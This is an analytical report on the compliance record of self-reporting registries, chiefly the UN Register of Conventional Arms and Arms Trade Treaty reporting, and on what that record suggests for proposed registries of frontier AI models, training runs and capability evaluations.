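# What the Compliance Record of Self-Reporting Registries Predicts for AI Model Disclosure

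## What a self-reporting registry is and how compliance is measured

A self-reporting registry is a central record that the parties it describes, usually called registrants, fill in themselves. Exporting governments send the United Nations yearly lists of the tanks and missiles they have shipped abroad. Drug companies and universities enter their clinical trials in public databases, ideally before the first patient joins. Since 2023, researchers have proposed similar registries for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and a few legislatures have begun to write reporting duties into law. Most of these AI duties are too new to have a compliance record, but the older registries have decades of evidence on how many registrants report, how late, how accurately, and what changes when a regulator can fine them.

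Governments commonly use registries, which *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) describes as centralised databases about particular products, services or economic actors. Its examples include food facilities, which register with the US Food and Drug Administration, and chemical suppliers, which must register with a European agency any substance they make or import above one tonne a year. Inspectors for the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins visit laboratories to confirm what they declare, but for some other registries the government receives only the filing.

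### Why governments rely on self-reporting

The most obvious reason registries rely on self-reporting is that registrants have the information and governments do not. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that policymakers knew about generative AI only what companies had chosen to disclose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar point in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, writing that the world cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories and offering some figures of its own. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, rests on the same premise. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law leaves companies, which hold much of the relevant technical expertise,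 to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can check their claims.

The other reason is cost. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that self-reporting saves enforcement resources, because nobody has to detect the people who come forward, and that it spares those people the risk of a larger fine. In a hypothetical case, a factory that spills chemicals has a one in ten chance of being caught and fined $10,000, so a spill costs it $1,000 on average. If the regulator lets the factory report the spill and pay just under $1,000 for certain, the factory prefers to report, spilling is about as unattractive as before, and investigators can spend their time on factories that don't report.

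The scheme depends on the one-in-ten chance of detection. If that chance falls to zero, a violator who stays silent faces no penalty, and reporting only makes the violator worse off. Registries of arms exports, trials or AI models differ from Kaplow and Shavell's case in that the registrant has usually done nothing wrong, so reporting requires only staff time and some loss of secrecy. But even a small burden can be enough to discourage a report if nobody would notice its absence.

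### The three AI registries

An AI model gets its abilities from a training run, which computes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) from data. Developers measure the size of a run in arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, laws often use a compute threshold instead, which is an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. The text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations and counts later tuning as well as the original run. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, for models with "systemic risk."

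The idea of a registry of frontier models comes partly from a 2023 Carnegie commentary, in which Hadfield and colleagues proposed that developers confidentially file a description of each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Later proposals add fields such as security measures and test results. Two existing laws set up parts of such a registry. Under the AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In New York, according to the State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must file its names, addresses, owners and contact persons, but the statute's list includes nothing about its models.

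A registry of training runs would also cover models that a developer abandons or keeps for internal use, because it would record the computation rather than the product. A filing might give the planned start, the computing cluster, the expected number of operations and how the developer will protect the resulting parameters. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came close to this. It required companies to report on planned and ongoing training above 10^26 operations, and on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, according to a 2024 review by the research group Convergence Analysis. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want far more detailed records, in which each company logs its computing jobs and the processor-hours they used.

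The timing of a filing matters more for training runs than for models. A cluster of the size named in the 2023 order, at full theoretical speed, would perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours and 10^26 in under 12 days. Real runs are slower, but a developer who learned on the first day that a run would cross the European threshold could still finish it before the two-week deadline. A registry meant to give warning would therefore need prospective registration, in which developers file before the work begins.

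The third registry would hold dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could carry out acts such as a biological or cyber attack, or give serious help with them. A filing would name the model version, the test, the testers and the result. It would also have to state the test conditions, because a score means little without them. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap on how much computing an AI agent may use during a test changes its measured capability. Current requirements come close to such a registry but don't create one. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A federal bill introduced in June would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would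 Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

### Four measures of compliance

"Compliance" with a registry can mean at least four things, and they do not move together.

The reporting rate is the number of reports received divided by the number due, as of a stated date. The on-time rate has the same denominator but counts only reports that arrived by the deadline. Accuracy is harder to measure, and the best check is usually a counterparty report, meaning a report of the same event by someone else involved in it, such as the country that imported the arms. The match rate is the share of entries that agree with the counterparty report. Public access is the share of filed reports that anyone outside the registry can read; the rest are private reports.

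Suppose two registries each require 20 countries to report the previous year's exports of armoured vehicles by 31 May, and a researcher counts the results in December.

| Measure | Registry A | Registry B |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate | 18 of 20 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| On-time rate | 6 of 20 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Match rate, for sales that importers also reported | 25 of 50 (50%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
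| Public access | 9 of 18 (50%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Registry A's staff can truthfully say that nine in ten countries comply. But a journalist can read nine reports there and ten in Registry B, and those in Registry B are far more likely to be accurate. A ministry watching for a neighbour's sudden arms build-up would care most about whether reports arrive on time, and neither registry would serve it well.

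A compliance rate needs a date and a stated base. The Arms Trade Treaty obliges its members to report their arms exports and imports each year. According to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a set of slides from the treaty's secretariat, 72 of 113 reports for 2024 (64%) had arrived by the members' 2025 conference. The rate was 68% in a March 2026 edition of the slides and 69% by late August. Late reports arrive for years, so the most recent year tends to look worse than earlier ones for that reason alone. Nijs also puts on-time reporting for 2025 at 41% without giving the base. If the base is the 115 reports due, about 47 states met the deadline, but if it is the 70 received, only 29 did.

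Match rates can also mislead. Two honest governments can disagree because one counts a sale when it signs the contract and the other when the vehicles arrive, and two governments can agree on a false figure. When no second party reports an event, a checker has to compare the report with another document, such as the journal article from a registered trial.

### The denominator problem

Calculating a reporting rate requires a list of who was due to report. The Arms Trade Treaty has such a list because its secretariat knows who the members are and when each one's duty to report began. Many registries record events that nobody outside knows about until the registrant files, so the number of reports due has to be estimated.

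The reporting rate for AI models is hard to measure because the number of models that should be reported is uncertain. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If developers had submitted 100 notifications by then, the reporting rate would be 97% at the bottom of the forecast range and 33% at the top. Both rates count every model in the forecast, including any that European law does not cover.

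Estimates of past training have not been reliable either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) could cite only outside analysts' estimates of which models exceeded California's threshold. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes the later reinforcement-learning stage of training, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, so it is comparable with California's way of counting. An audit of Anthropic's filings based on the public estimates might have listed some reports as missing that were never due. Audits probably more often overlook reports that were due, because a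 developer whom nobody suspects of a large run is left out of both the numerator and the denominator, which makes the compliance rate look better than it is.

The threshold is also in dispute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June. Moving the threshold would change who is due to report, even if developers did nothing differently.

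Legislators have recognized part of the problem of identifying who must file. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model that no one has notified, if the Commission becomes aware of it. New York will publish a list of the developers who have filed, but the list won't show how many were required to.

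One partial remedy is to count registrants instead of events. If every known developer above a certain size must file each quarter, even if only a nil report (a statement that there was nothing to declare), a missing report is easy to notice. SB 53's summaries of internal risk come close to this design because they are due every three months. But according to AGORA's copy of the statute, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by writing to the Office of Emergency Services, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The office can calculate a reporting rate, but outsiders probably cannot.

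The remedy also leaves a gap inside each company, because a developer can file on time every quarter and still omit a test whose result it disliked. Of the three AI registries, the one for dangerous-capability evaluations has the denominator that is hardest to establish, since an evaluation can take a few people a few days and leave no trace outside the company.

### Voluntary, unpunished and enforced regimes

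How much this matters to a registrant depends on the consequences of not reporting. In an enforced regime, the law requires the report, and an authority looks for failures and penalises them. In an unpunished regime, the law requires the report, but nothing happens to those who don't report. In a voluntary regime, reporting is not required.

A statute whose fines nobody levies works much like one without fines, so whether the AI laws in California, the European Union and New York count as enforced will depend on whether officials use their powers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. European officials have had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new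 transparency requirements*. New York's governor signed the final version of its law in March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing. A full year without a filing would cost $365,000, less than a tenth of one per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold California uses to define a large developer.

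The Arms Trade Treaty requires annual reports but does not punish states that fail to submit them. The Stimson Center's *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* describes a steady decline in compliance since reporting began.

It can be hard to tell whether a regime is voluntary. When the US government was close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the framework was truly voluntary. A developer that depends on government contracts or export permissions may not feel free to decline. Reporting rates are also harder to define for voluntary registries, because no report is ever due. Analysts use the number of parties invited to report as the denominator. For an arms trade register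 open to every member of the United Nations, that is 193 states, including many with no arms trade to declare.

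## The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms is a voluntary register, open to every UN member, in which governments declare the heavy weapons they exported and imported in the previous year. It was created in response to the Gulf War, and governments have been filing since 1993, long enough to see what became of the register once the war was no longer recent.

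### How the register works

Diplomats discussed an arms register at the League of Nations in the 1920s, but governments agreed on one only after the Gulf War of 1990–91, which persuaded many of them that a build-up of advanced weapons could help cause a war. In December 1991 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 46/36 L, which set up the register. Of the 166 member states, 150 voted in favour, none voted against, two abstained and 14 did not vote, according to *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024). All three work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which compiles its own database of arms deliveries and has studied the register since its first year. The register's founders hoped that states would be less likely to misjudge their neighbours if they could see what those neighbours were buying, and that diplomats would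 learn of a dangerous build-up early enough to respond.

Governments report on seven categories of weapon. The definitions, shortened here from the SIPRI paper, have hardly changed since 1991.

| Category | What counts |
|---|---|
| I. Battle tanks | At least 16.5 tons unladen, with a high-velocity direct-fire gun of 75 mm or more |
| II. Armoured combat vehicles | Carry at least four infantry soldiers, or a weapon of 12.5 mm or more, or a missile launcher |
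| III. Large-calibre artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of 75 mm or more |
| IV. Combat aircraft | Fixed-wing aircraft, crewed or not, designed or modified to use weapons |
| V. Attack helicopters | Rotary-wing aircraft, crewed or not, designed or modified to use weapons |
| VI. Warships | Armed ships and submarines of 500 tons or more, or smaller ones whose missiles or torpedoes reach 25 km |
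| VII. Missiles and launchers | Rockets and missiles with a range of 25 km or more, their launchers, and portable anti-aircraft systems |

Each year, usually in February, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) asks every government to report to the register (UNROCA) by 31 May. The minimum is one number per category and partner country. A state that bought ten tanks of one type and 15 of another from the same supplier can simply report 25 Category I imports from that supplier, though the form has room for model names and comments. A state with no transfers should send a nil report. The latest request, UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), also lets governments that expect no trade in major arms for three years file a "rolling" nil report that stays valid for that period.

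Because exporters and importers both report, every delivery should appear in the register twice. The UN publishes the filings, so anyone can compare a state's report with its counterparty's.

Governments "in a position to do so" may also report their military holdings and the weapons they bought from their own factories, but only four reported such purchases in the 2022 round, according to *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. A country that builds its own tanks can therefore file a complete report that doesn't mention them. Small arms such as rifles and machine guns are outside the seven categories, but since 2016 the UN has strongly encouraged governments to report them as well. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted to adapt the register's scope along lines that the Secretary-General had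 recommended that year.

### Participation since 1992

The UN received between 85 and 99 reports a year in the 1990s, according to SIPRI (2015). The number peaked for transfers made in 2001, with about two-thirds of UN members reporting on that year. Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, counted 124 reports for 2001, while SIPRI's earlier figure was 126. The total stayed above 100 for transfers up to 2006 and then fell. It was 62 for 2013, 45 for 2016 and 48, or a quarter of members, for 2017.

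Much of the fall came from a decline in nil reports, which declare no weapons. They made up an average of 59% of submissions in 2000–2003 but 10% for 2020, according to *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022). If the 59% held for 2001, about 73 of that year's 124 reports were nil and only about 51 listed any weapons, which is close to the total number of reports, including nil reports, for 2016 and 2017. Most of the governments that stopped reporting had probably been filing nil reports, but some states with real arms trade also dropped out. Israel had reported every year until it stopped around 2013, and neither India nor Pakistan reported for that year, although India returned for 2014.

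A group of government experts who reviewed the register in 2022 said states had stopped reporting because of thin staffing, overlapping reporting duties, the small size of the UN team that could follow up on late reports, and a feeling that the register had little bearing on problems such as terrorism or organised crime. Officials in South East Asia told SIPRI that the time from the February request to the May deadline was too short, because several agencies had to agree on the figures and release them. Staff turnover made this harder.

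Lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation, though. Wezeman found 18 UN members that had reported their 2017 transfers to the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat, where reporting is compulsory, but had sent nothing to the register. The two forms are almost identical, so these governments had already done the work, but a voluntary request wasn't enough to make them report to the register too.

Now that most nil reports have stopped, readers of the register cannot tell whether a government that files no report has nothing to declare or prefers not to declare its transfers.

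Participation has since recovered in part. As with the Arms Trade Treaty, the figures depend on when one counts.

| Year of transfers | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 58 (September 2015) | 62 (March 2019) |
| 2014 | 35 (July 2015) | 56 (March 2019) |
| 2021 | 40 (August 2022) | 65 (August 2026) |
| 2022 | 74 (October 2024) | 79 (August 2026) |
| 2024 | 68 (October 2025) | 76 (August 2026) |
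| 2025 | 72 (August 2026) | – |

The 2015 and 2019 figures come from SIPRI and the August 2022 figure from UNIDIR. The October 2024 and October 2025 figures come from *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025), a Stimson Center study of the Arms Trade Treaty. The August 2026 figures come from Nijs and count both the reports in the register's database and those that appear only on UNODA's website.

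UNIDIR asked in a commentary whether the register was dying. By late August 2022, only 40 states had reported on 2021, which made it look like the worst year ever, but 25 more eventually did. By the same point in 2026, 72 states had reported on 2025. The improvement is partly due to a 2021 decision that lets Arms Trade Treaty members have their treaty reports forwarded to the register. Still, 72 states is only 37% of the UN's membership, and the register received more reports than that in every year of the 1990s.

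Official totals also differ. UNODA's yearbook gives 65 submissions for 2024, while the office's 2026 request to governments gives 71, presumably because six arrived late. The UN has also missed some reports. Its annual report on 2017 included submissions from 36 states, but Wezeman found that four more (Austria, Moldova, Monaco and Mongolia) had filed through an old database that the UN had discontinued but left online, and that another eight had filed late. These 12 submissions raised the total by a third. The late filers included China, France and the Netherlands, three of the ten largest exporters, and India, the largest importer.

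For 2026, UNODA told governments that it would publish their submissions through the online database. It linked this to a wider UN effort to improve how the organisation delivers mandated outputs, including the Secretary-General's reports. The Secretary-General had published a report on the register every year through 2025. A live database releases information sooner, but a report also records which governments had reported by a given date. Without one, anyone who wants to measure lateness will have to save copies of the database.

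### Head count and volume

Only a quarter of UN members reported for 2017, but they included all of the ten largest arms exporters except Israel. According to SIPRI's database, those ten countries accounted for 89% of the volume of major arms exports in 2013–17, and the nine that reported accounted for 86%. Since some smaller exporters also reported, Wezeman considered it plausible that the register captured over 90% of the global arms trade, as UNODA claimed.

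Importers were much worse at reporting. Of the ten largest, only India, China and Australia filed for 2017. Those three took 20% of import volume in 2013–17, while the top ten took 52%. All importers' reports combined covered substantially less than half of the trade.

The register works as well as it does because a single exporter's report covers many buyers. For 2017, 29 exporting governments named 86 recipient countries, 53 of which had filed nothing themselves. A government could do little to keep its purchases quiet if its supplier reported them.

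Exporters' reports help most in the regions for which the register was intended, where few states report. For 2017, one of the 15 states in the Middle East and one of the 54 in Africa reported, compared with 36 of 47 in Europe. Saudi Arabia, the second-largest importer of the period, had never submitted a report as of 2015, according to SIPRI. Qatar reported for 2013, but only to say that it was not seeking to stockpile surplus weapons, at a time when it was announcing larger arms purchases than ever before. An outsider using the register to follow the build-up in the Middle East would have to rely almost entirely on what exporters disclosed.

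The 90% estimate is generous in two ways. It treats all of a country's exports as captured once the country files a report, even if the report is incomplete. It also leaves out weapons that a country builds at home under a foreign licence or assembles from imported kits, though these would probably worry its neighbours about as much as imported ones. According to SIPRI, India's report for 2014 excluded a substantial number of Russian-designed tanks and combat aircraft of this kind, and UNIDIR notes that many states are turning to such arrangements.

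The denominator for coverage by volume is SIPRI's estimate of total arms transfers, which it compiles from company announcements, official statements and press reports. SIPRI can do this because tanks and frigates are large and because manufacturers, ministries and journalists discuss them publicly. Outside estimates of AI training runs have been much less reliable.

### Checking exporters against importers

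Wezeman tested how complete the reports submitted for 2017 were by checking whether each transfer also appeared in the other party's report. He counted in lines, where a line is one entry, such as a number of tanks sent to one country.

Exporters filed 306 lines. Wezeman excluded 78 because the weapons fell outside the seven categories or were not for military use, or because the numbers were wrong. He also excluded six from Italy, which had given totals without naming buyers. Another 141 could not be checked because the importer had not reported. The remaining 81 should have had a matching entry in an importer's report, and 20 (25%) did.

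Importers filed 83 lines. After the same exclusions, 53 should have had a mirror entry in an exporter's report. Again 20 did, or 38%.

Wezeman used a lenient standard for a match, accepting numbers that differed by up to 25% and, where one or both sides had not described the weapons, rough agreement on the total for the category. If each transfer is counted once, the two lists contain roughly 114 transfers that both parties should have reported. The parties agreed on 20 of these (18%), while 61 were found only in the exporters' list and 33 only in the importers'.

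An earlier SIPRI test gave similar results. For transfers in 2014, SIPRI found 50 cases in which both countries had filed a report. The entries agreed exactly in five cases, and in six the countries reported different numbers. In the other 39, one of the two had left the transfer out of its report. Both countries therefore reported the transfer in 22% of cases. SIPRI ran this test in September 2015, when many reports had yet to arrive. Late reports could only have added cases, and the 39 omissions would have remained unless governments corrected the reports they had already filed.

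Some of the disagreement arises because governments can interpret the categories differently. One may report a vehicle that another thinks falls outside them. In its report for 2014, Ireland listed six machine guns, imported for testing, under battle tanks.

Discrepancies also arise when countries date the same transfer differently, as when a ship changes hands in one year and sails home the next. The United Kingdom did not report actual deliveries of some aircraft. For 2014 it declared eight Typhoon fighters sent to Saudi Arabia, while the manufacturer, BAE Systems, said it had delivered 11. The government explained elsewhere that its figure was an annual average based on export licences lasting several years.

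Governments also disagree about what a transfer is. The United States does not report weapons it leases or lends, because it keeps legal ownership, but the countries receiving them often report them.

States also withhold some figures for secrecy, mostly on missiles, because the size of a missile stock helps show how long a country could fight. For 2017, China reported a missile export to Pakistan with the quantity "Not declared", and Sweden marked its quantities "Classified". Australia also withheld the number of Category VII items it had imported from the United States, but the American report listed four.

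A match rate of 25% therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of the entries are false. But when two entries conflict, they rarely contain enough detail for a reader outside government to tell which is right.

Plain omissions are harder to excuse. Russia delivered at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus in 2017, according to a mid-year announcement, and the tanks took part in an exercise a few months later. Both countries filed reports for 2017, and neither listed the tanks. A matching test can't detect this kind of omission because neither report has an entry to compare. Russia also delivered up to 15 MiG-29M fighters and up to 15 Ka-52 attack helicopters to Egypt that year. Russian media, the manufacturer and the presidential office all reported the deliveries, but Russia left them out of its submission, and Egypt did not file one. Wezeman suggested that such gaps may come from mistakes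 in compiling the reports or from an agreement between buyer and seller to keep a deal out of the register.

Errors in the American reports look more likely to come from carelessness than concealment. The United States reported the first 18 of 36 Apache helicopters sold to South Korea but omitted the other 18, which it delivered in 2017. For 2013 it reported sending 20 F-16 fighters to Egypt, but it had delivered only eight before suspending most military aid. SIPRI noted that the deliveries missing from the American reports had all appeared in other sources, including Pentagon and State Department publications.

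Nil reports also need checking. Exporters named 86 countries as customers in 2017. Of these, 33 filed reports, and 15 of the 33 declared no imports, contradicting the exporters' filings. Some of these contradictions are probably harmless, since exporters also list museum pieces and weapons sent abroad for repair.

### What the reports have been used for

Despite these faults, the register has made new information public. France's report for 2017 listed more than 600 armoured vehicles sent to nine countries, with quantities that no other source had given. China and Russia, which publish little else about their arms sales, have reported in most years, although they give only totals by category. Russia declared 12 combat aircraft delivered to Vietnam in 2021 without naming the type, whereas Belarus identified the four aircraft it sent to Serbia that year as MiG-29s.

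Holtom and colleagues, who have advised the register's expert reviews, could point to one prominent case in which a filing contributed to an investigation. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying military equipment from Ukraine to Kenya. Shortly before, Ukraine had reported deliveries of tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya to the register. Journalists and arms specialists working with the UN established that at least some of the weapons sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan. Governments used Ukraine's entry in confidential talks, and because the entry was public, it also informed a debate about Kenya's role.

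The diversion came to light through a hijacking and the inquiries that followed, not through the filing. The filing did provide an official statement from the seller about what it had sent and to whom, recorded before anyone had a reason to distort it. Other cases may exist, since governments usually hold such consultations in private, but there is little public evidence of the register preventing or exposing a dangerous transfer in more than thirty years.

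### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defines withdrawal from a UN entity as ceasing to participate in it or fund it, as far as the law permits. Because the register has no membership, withdrawal means that the United States stops submitting reports. No treaty prevented this, and the United States faced no penalty for it.

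The United States may already have stopped reporting. Stohl and Bramlett found that, by 5 October 2025, only six states outside the Arms Trade Treaty had reported on their 2024 transfers: Belarus, Israel, Kuwait, Thailand, Türkiye and Ukraine. The United States, Russia and India had not. Some of them may have filed later in the year, as large exporters often have.

According to UNODA's page on the register, 175 states have reported at least once, and "relatively consistent reporting" by the largest exporters brings coverage to around 90% of the volume of the arms trade. That figure would not hold if the biggest exporters stopped reporting. The United States and Russia were the two largest of the ten countries that accounted for 89% of exports in 2013–17. If all ten had exported equal amounts, losing two would have cut the register's coverage by about 18 percentage points, and the real loss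 would be larger because these were the top two. Importers could fill part of the gap by declaring what they bought from the United States, but in 2017 they filed barely a quarter as many lines as exporters did.

The number of reports does not reflect any of this. By 23 August 2026, 72 states had reported on their 2025 transfers, four more than had reported on their 2024 transfers by October 2025.

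## Annual reports under the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to report most of what the UN register only requests. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in 2013, it took effect in December 2014, and by August 2026 it had 118 members. Members must control their arms exports, refuse sales of arms they know would be used for genocide or war crimes, and report each year on the arms they bought and sold. Many also report to the register on an almost identical form, so comparing the two sets of reports can show what a legal duty adds.

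### The duty and its limits

Article 13(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty (2013) requires each member to send the treaty's secretariat, by 31 May, a report on its exports and imports of conventional arms in the previous calendar year. The report covers the register's seven categories and small arms and light weapons, which governments may leave out of the register. Members can report either authorised or actual transfers, and they can reuse their register filing if it includes small arms. In practice, the secretariat counts a report as on time if it arrives by 7 June.

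The same article lets members leave out "commercially sensitive or national security information". Each government decides for itself what qualifies, and the treaty assigns no one to review the decision. It is also unclear whether the public should see the reports. The treaty calls for them to be "made available, and distributed to States Parties", and many governments have taken this to mean they can restrict a report to the secretariat and the other members.

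A member that doesn't report faces no penalty. The article headed "Enforcement" only obliges states to enforce their own national laws, and members settle disputes about the treaty by mutual consent. The secretariat receives and distributes reports but cannot inspect or fine anyone. The treaty does offer help, including a voluntary trust fund for members that need money or expertise to comply.

### How many reports arrive, and when

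By 27 August 2026 the secretariat had received 70 of the 115 reports due on 2025 transfers, or 61%. The table gives Nijs's figures for every year. The first-conference column shows the reporting rate when members held their first annual conference after the deadline, usually in August. Nijs gives no such figure for 2019.

| Year of transfers | Reports due | Received by first conference | Received by August 2026 | On time | Private, as share of reports received |
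|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 72% | 87% | 49% | 8% |
| 2016 | 75 | 63% | 79% | 41% | 12% |
| 2017 | 89 | 54% | 75% | 42% | 15% |
| 2018 | 92 | 60% | 78% | 50% | 22% |
| 2019 | 97 | – | 77% | 38% | 29% |
| 2020 | 105 | 54% | 75% | 44% | 35% |
| 2021 | 110 | 57% | 73% | 44% | 34% |
| 2022 | 110 | 58% | 73% | 35% | 33% |
| 2023 | 112 | 57% | 72% | 46% | 30% |
| 2024 | 113 | 64% | 69% | 44% | 31% |
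| 2025 | 115 | 61% | 61% | 41% | 30% |

Nijs's August 2026 slides don't specify whether the on-time rate is a percentage of reports due or of reports received, but the figures for 2024 show that it is a percentage of reports due. Nijs put the 2024 rate at 65% in March 2026 and at 44% in August. Stohl and Bramlett, who confirmed the count with the secretariat, found that 50 states had met the deadline. Fifty is 65% of the 77 reports received by March and 44% of the 113 due. The 41% rate for 2025 therefore means that about 47 states reported on time, not the 29 it would mean if the rate were based on reports received.

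The first-conference column, which compares each year at the same age, shows that the reporting rate fell from 72% for 2015 to 54% for 2017. It has since stayed between 54% and 64%, with the two most recent years at the top of that range. The August 2026 column shows a decline from 87% for 2015 to 69% for 2024, but the older years have had longer to collect late reports. Late reports have added 15 to 21 percentage points to the rates for most of the earlier years. They may well do the same for 2024, since the 2023 rate was also 69% at about the same age.

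Eleven overdue annual reports arrived between March and August 2026, all from the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles, and one covered transfers in 2017. Reports this late improve a country's record, but they don't warn its neighbours in time.

The treaty's growth explains much of the remaining decline. According to the *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) from the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting, 83% of the 61 states that owed a report for 2015 had submitted their 2024 reports by March. The rate for all states required to report was 68%, which implies that only about half of the 52 states with later first deadlines had reported. The secretariat attributes the gap to many newer members' lack of established systems for controlling arms transfers. The first states to join were probably also the most committed, so a treaty's first-year reporting rate is likely to overstate later compliance.

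### The states that never report

In October 2025, Stohl and Bramlett found that of the 113 states that owed at least one report, 67 (59%) had filed every report due, 23 had filed some, and 23 had filed none. Late reports count toward a complete record, which is why 67 states have one although only 50 met the 2025 deadline.

Most governments that start reporting continue to do so. Of the 53 that reported for 2015, 49 also reported for 2023. Austria, Estonia, France, Hungary, Kazakhstan and Moldova lacked only the report for 2024.

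Stohl and Bramlett's figures imply that members owed 964 reports for 2015–2024 and had filed 705. The 23 states that had never reported owed 161 of the 259 missing reports, or 62%. If they had filed every report, the overall rate would have been 90% instead of 73%.

Twelve of the 23 states are in Africa and six are in the Americas. Guinea, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines each owed ten reports, one for every year since reporting began. The list changes slowly. The Bahamas and Guyana, which had owed reports since 2016, filed for the first time in 2025, and the Central African Republic and Togo followed in 2026, according to *Transparency and Reporting* (2026), a statement by Control Arms, a campaign group that monitors the treaty.

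### Lack of capacity or lack of will

Poverty and small size seem to matter a great deal to whether states report. Seventeen of the 23 persistent non-reporters are on the UN's lists of least developed countries or small island developing states. The Stimson Center, a think tank, surveyed 35 states and interviewed some of them for *Taking Stock of ATT Reporting Trends and Challenges* (2022). Its companion factsheet, *ATT Reporting Challenges* (2022), lists obstacles such as missing statistics, too little time and no designated official, but also reporting fatigue, worries about confidentiality and political interference. In 2025 the Stimson Center concluded that a lack of resources and capacity was the fundamental issue behind many of the difficulties.

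Compiling an annual report is harder than it looks from the short form, mainly because of small arms. A government may know how many tanks it bought last year, but rifles and pistols enter through several agencies that keep separate records. Paraguay has a digital system that tracks weapons from import to final user, but its officials told the working group that they still struggled to reconcile administrative data with customs data. In Cameroon, a project with money from the treaty's trust fund and advice from SIPRI had to start by identifying who held the figures, and ended with a written national procedure.

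Surveys can overstate the importance of capacity, though. A diplomat would rather blame a staff shortage than say that a minister doesn't care about the report, and governments that ignore the treaty may also ignore questionnaires about it.

States' reporting records point to a more mixed explanation. Nine of the 50 states that met the 2025 deadline were least developed countries or small island states, among them Benin, Sierra Leone and Palau. Antigua and Barbuda has filed every report it owes, while five of its small Caribbean neighbours have filed none. Lebanon and San Marino had never sent a report to the treaty secretariat by October 2025, yet both reported their 2024 transfers to the voluntary UN register. Their officials could evidently produce a report, although one that left out small arms would not have satisfied the treaty.

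Poverty can't explain France's late reports either. The French government already collects the information for its annual report to parliament on arms exports, but it filed its treaty report for 2023 after the following year's cut-off and had not filed for 2024 by October 2025. The treaty report probably isn't a priority for the officials who have to clear it.

*Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (Creamer and Simmons 2015) found that whether a government submitted the reports it owed under the Convention against Torture depended heavily on its institutional capacity, its commitment to human rights and what neighbouring countries did. The influence of neighbours might help explain the cluster of eastern Caribbean states that do not report under the Arms Trade Treaty, though Antigua and Barbuda is an exception.

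Among parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, lack of capacity better explains why most of the states that have never reported have not done so, while low priority better explains why richer states report late. Assistance could help the states that lack capacity but would do little to make richer states report on time, and the treaty has no other tool. When the working group's chair asked governments in March 2026 to describe or propose initiatives to improve reporting, none offered a specific one. In its recommendations to the August conference, the working group restated the expectation that members file promptly and encouraged those in difficulty to seek help.

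Governments may also see little benefit in reporting. According to a conference report from Wilton Park, a British forum for policy discussions, limited capacity and uneven use of the reported information both hold back reporting.

### What governments leave out

Stohl and Bramlett read all 50 public reports on 2024 transfers that were available in October 2025. In 15 of them, the government acknowledged withholding sensitive information. The true number may be higher, since a government can leave something out without ticking the box for withheld information.

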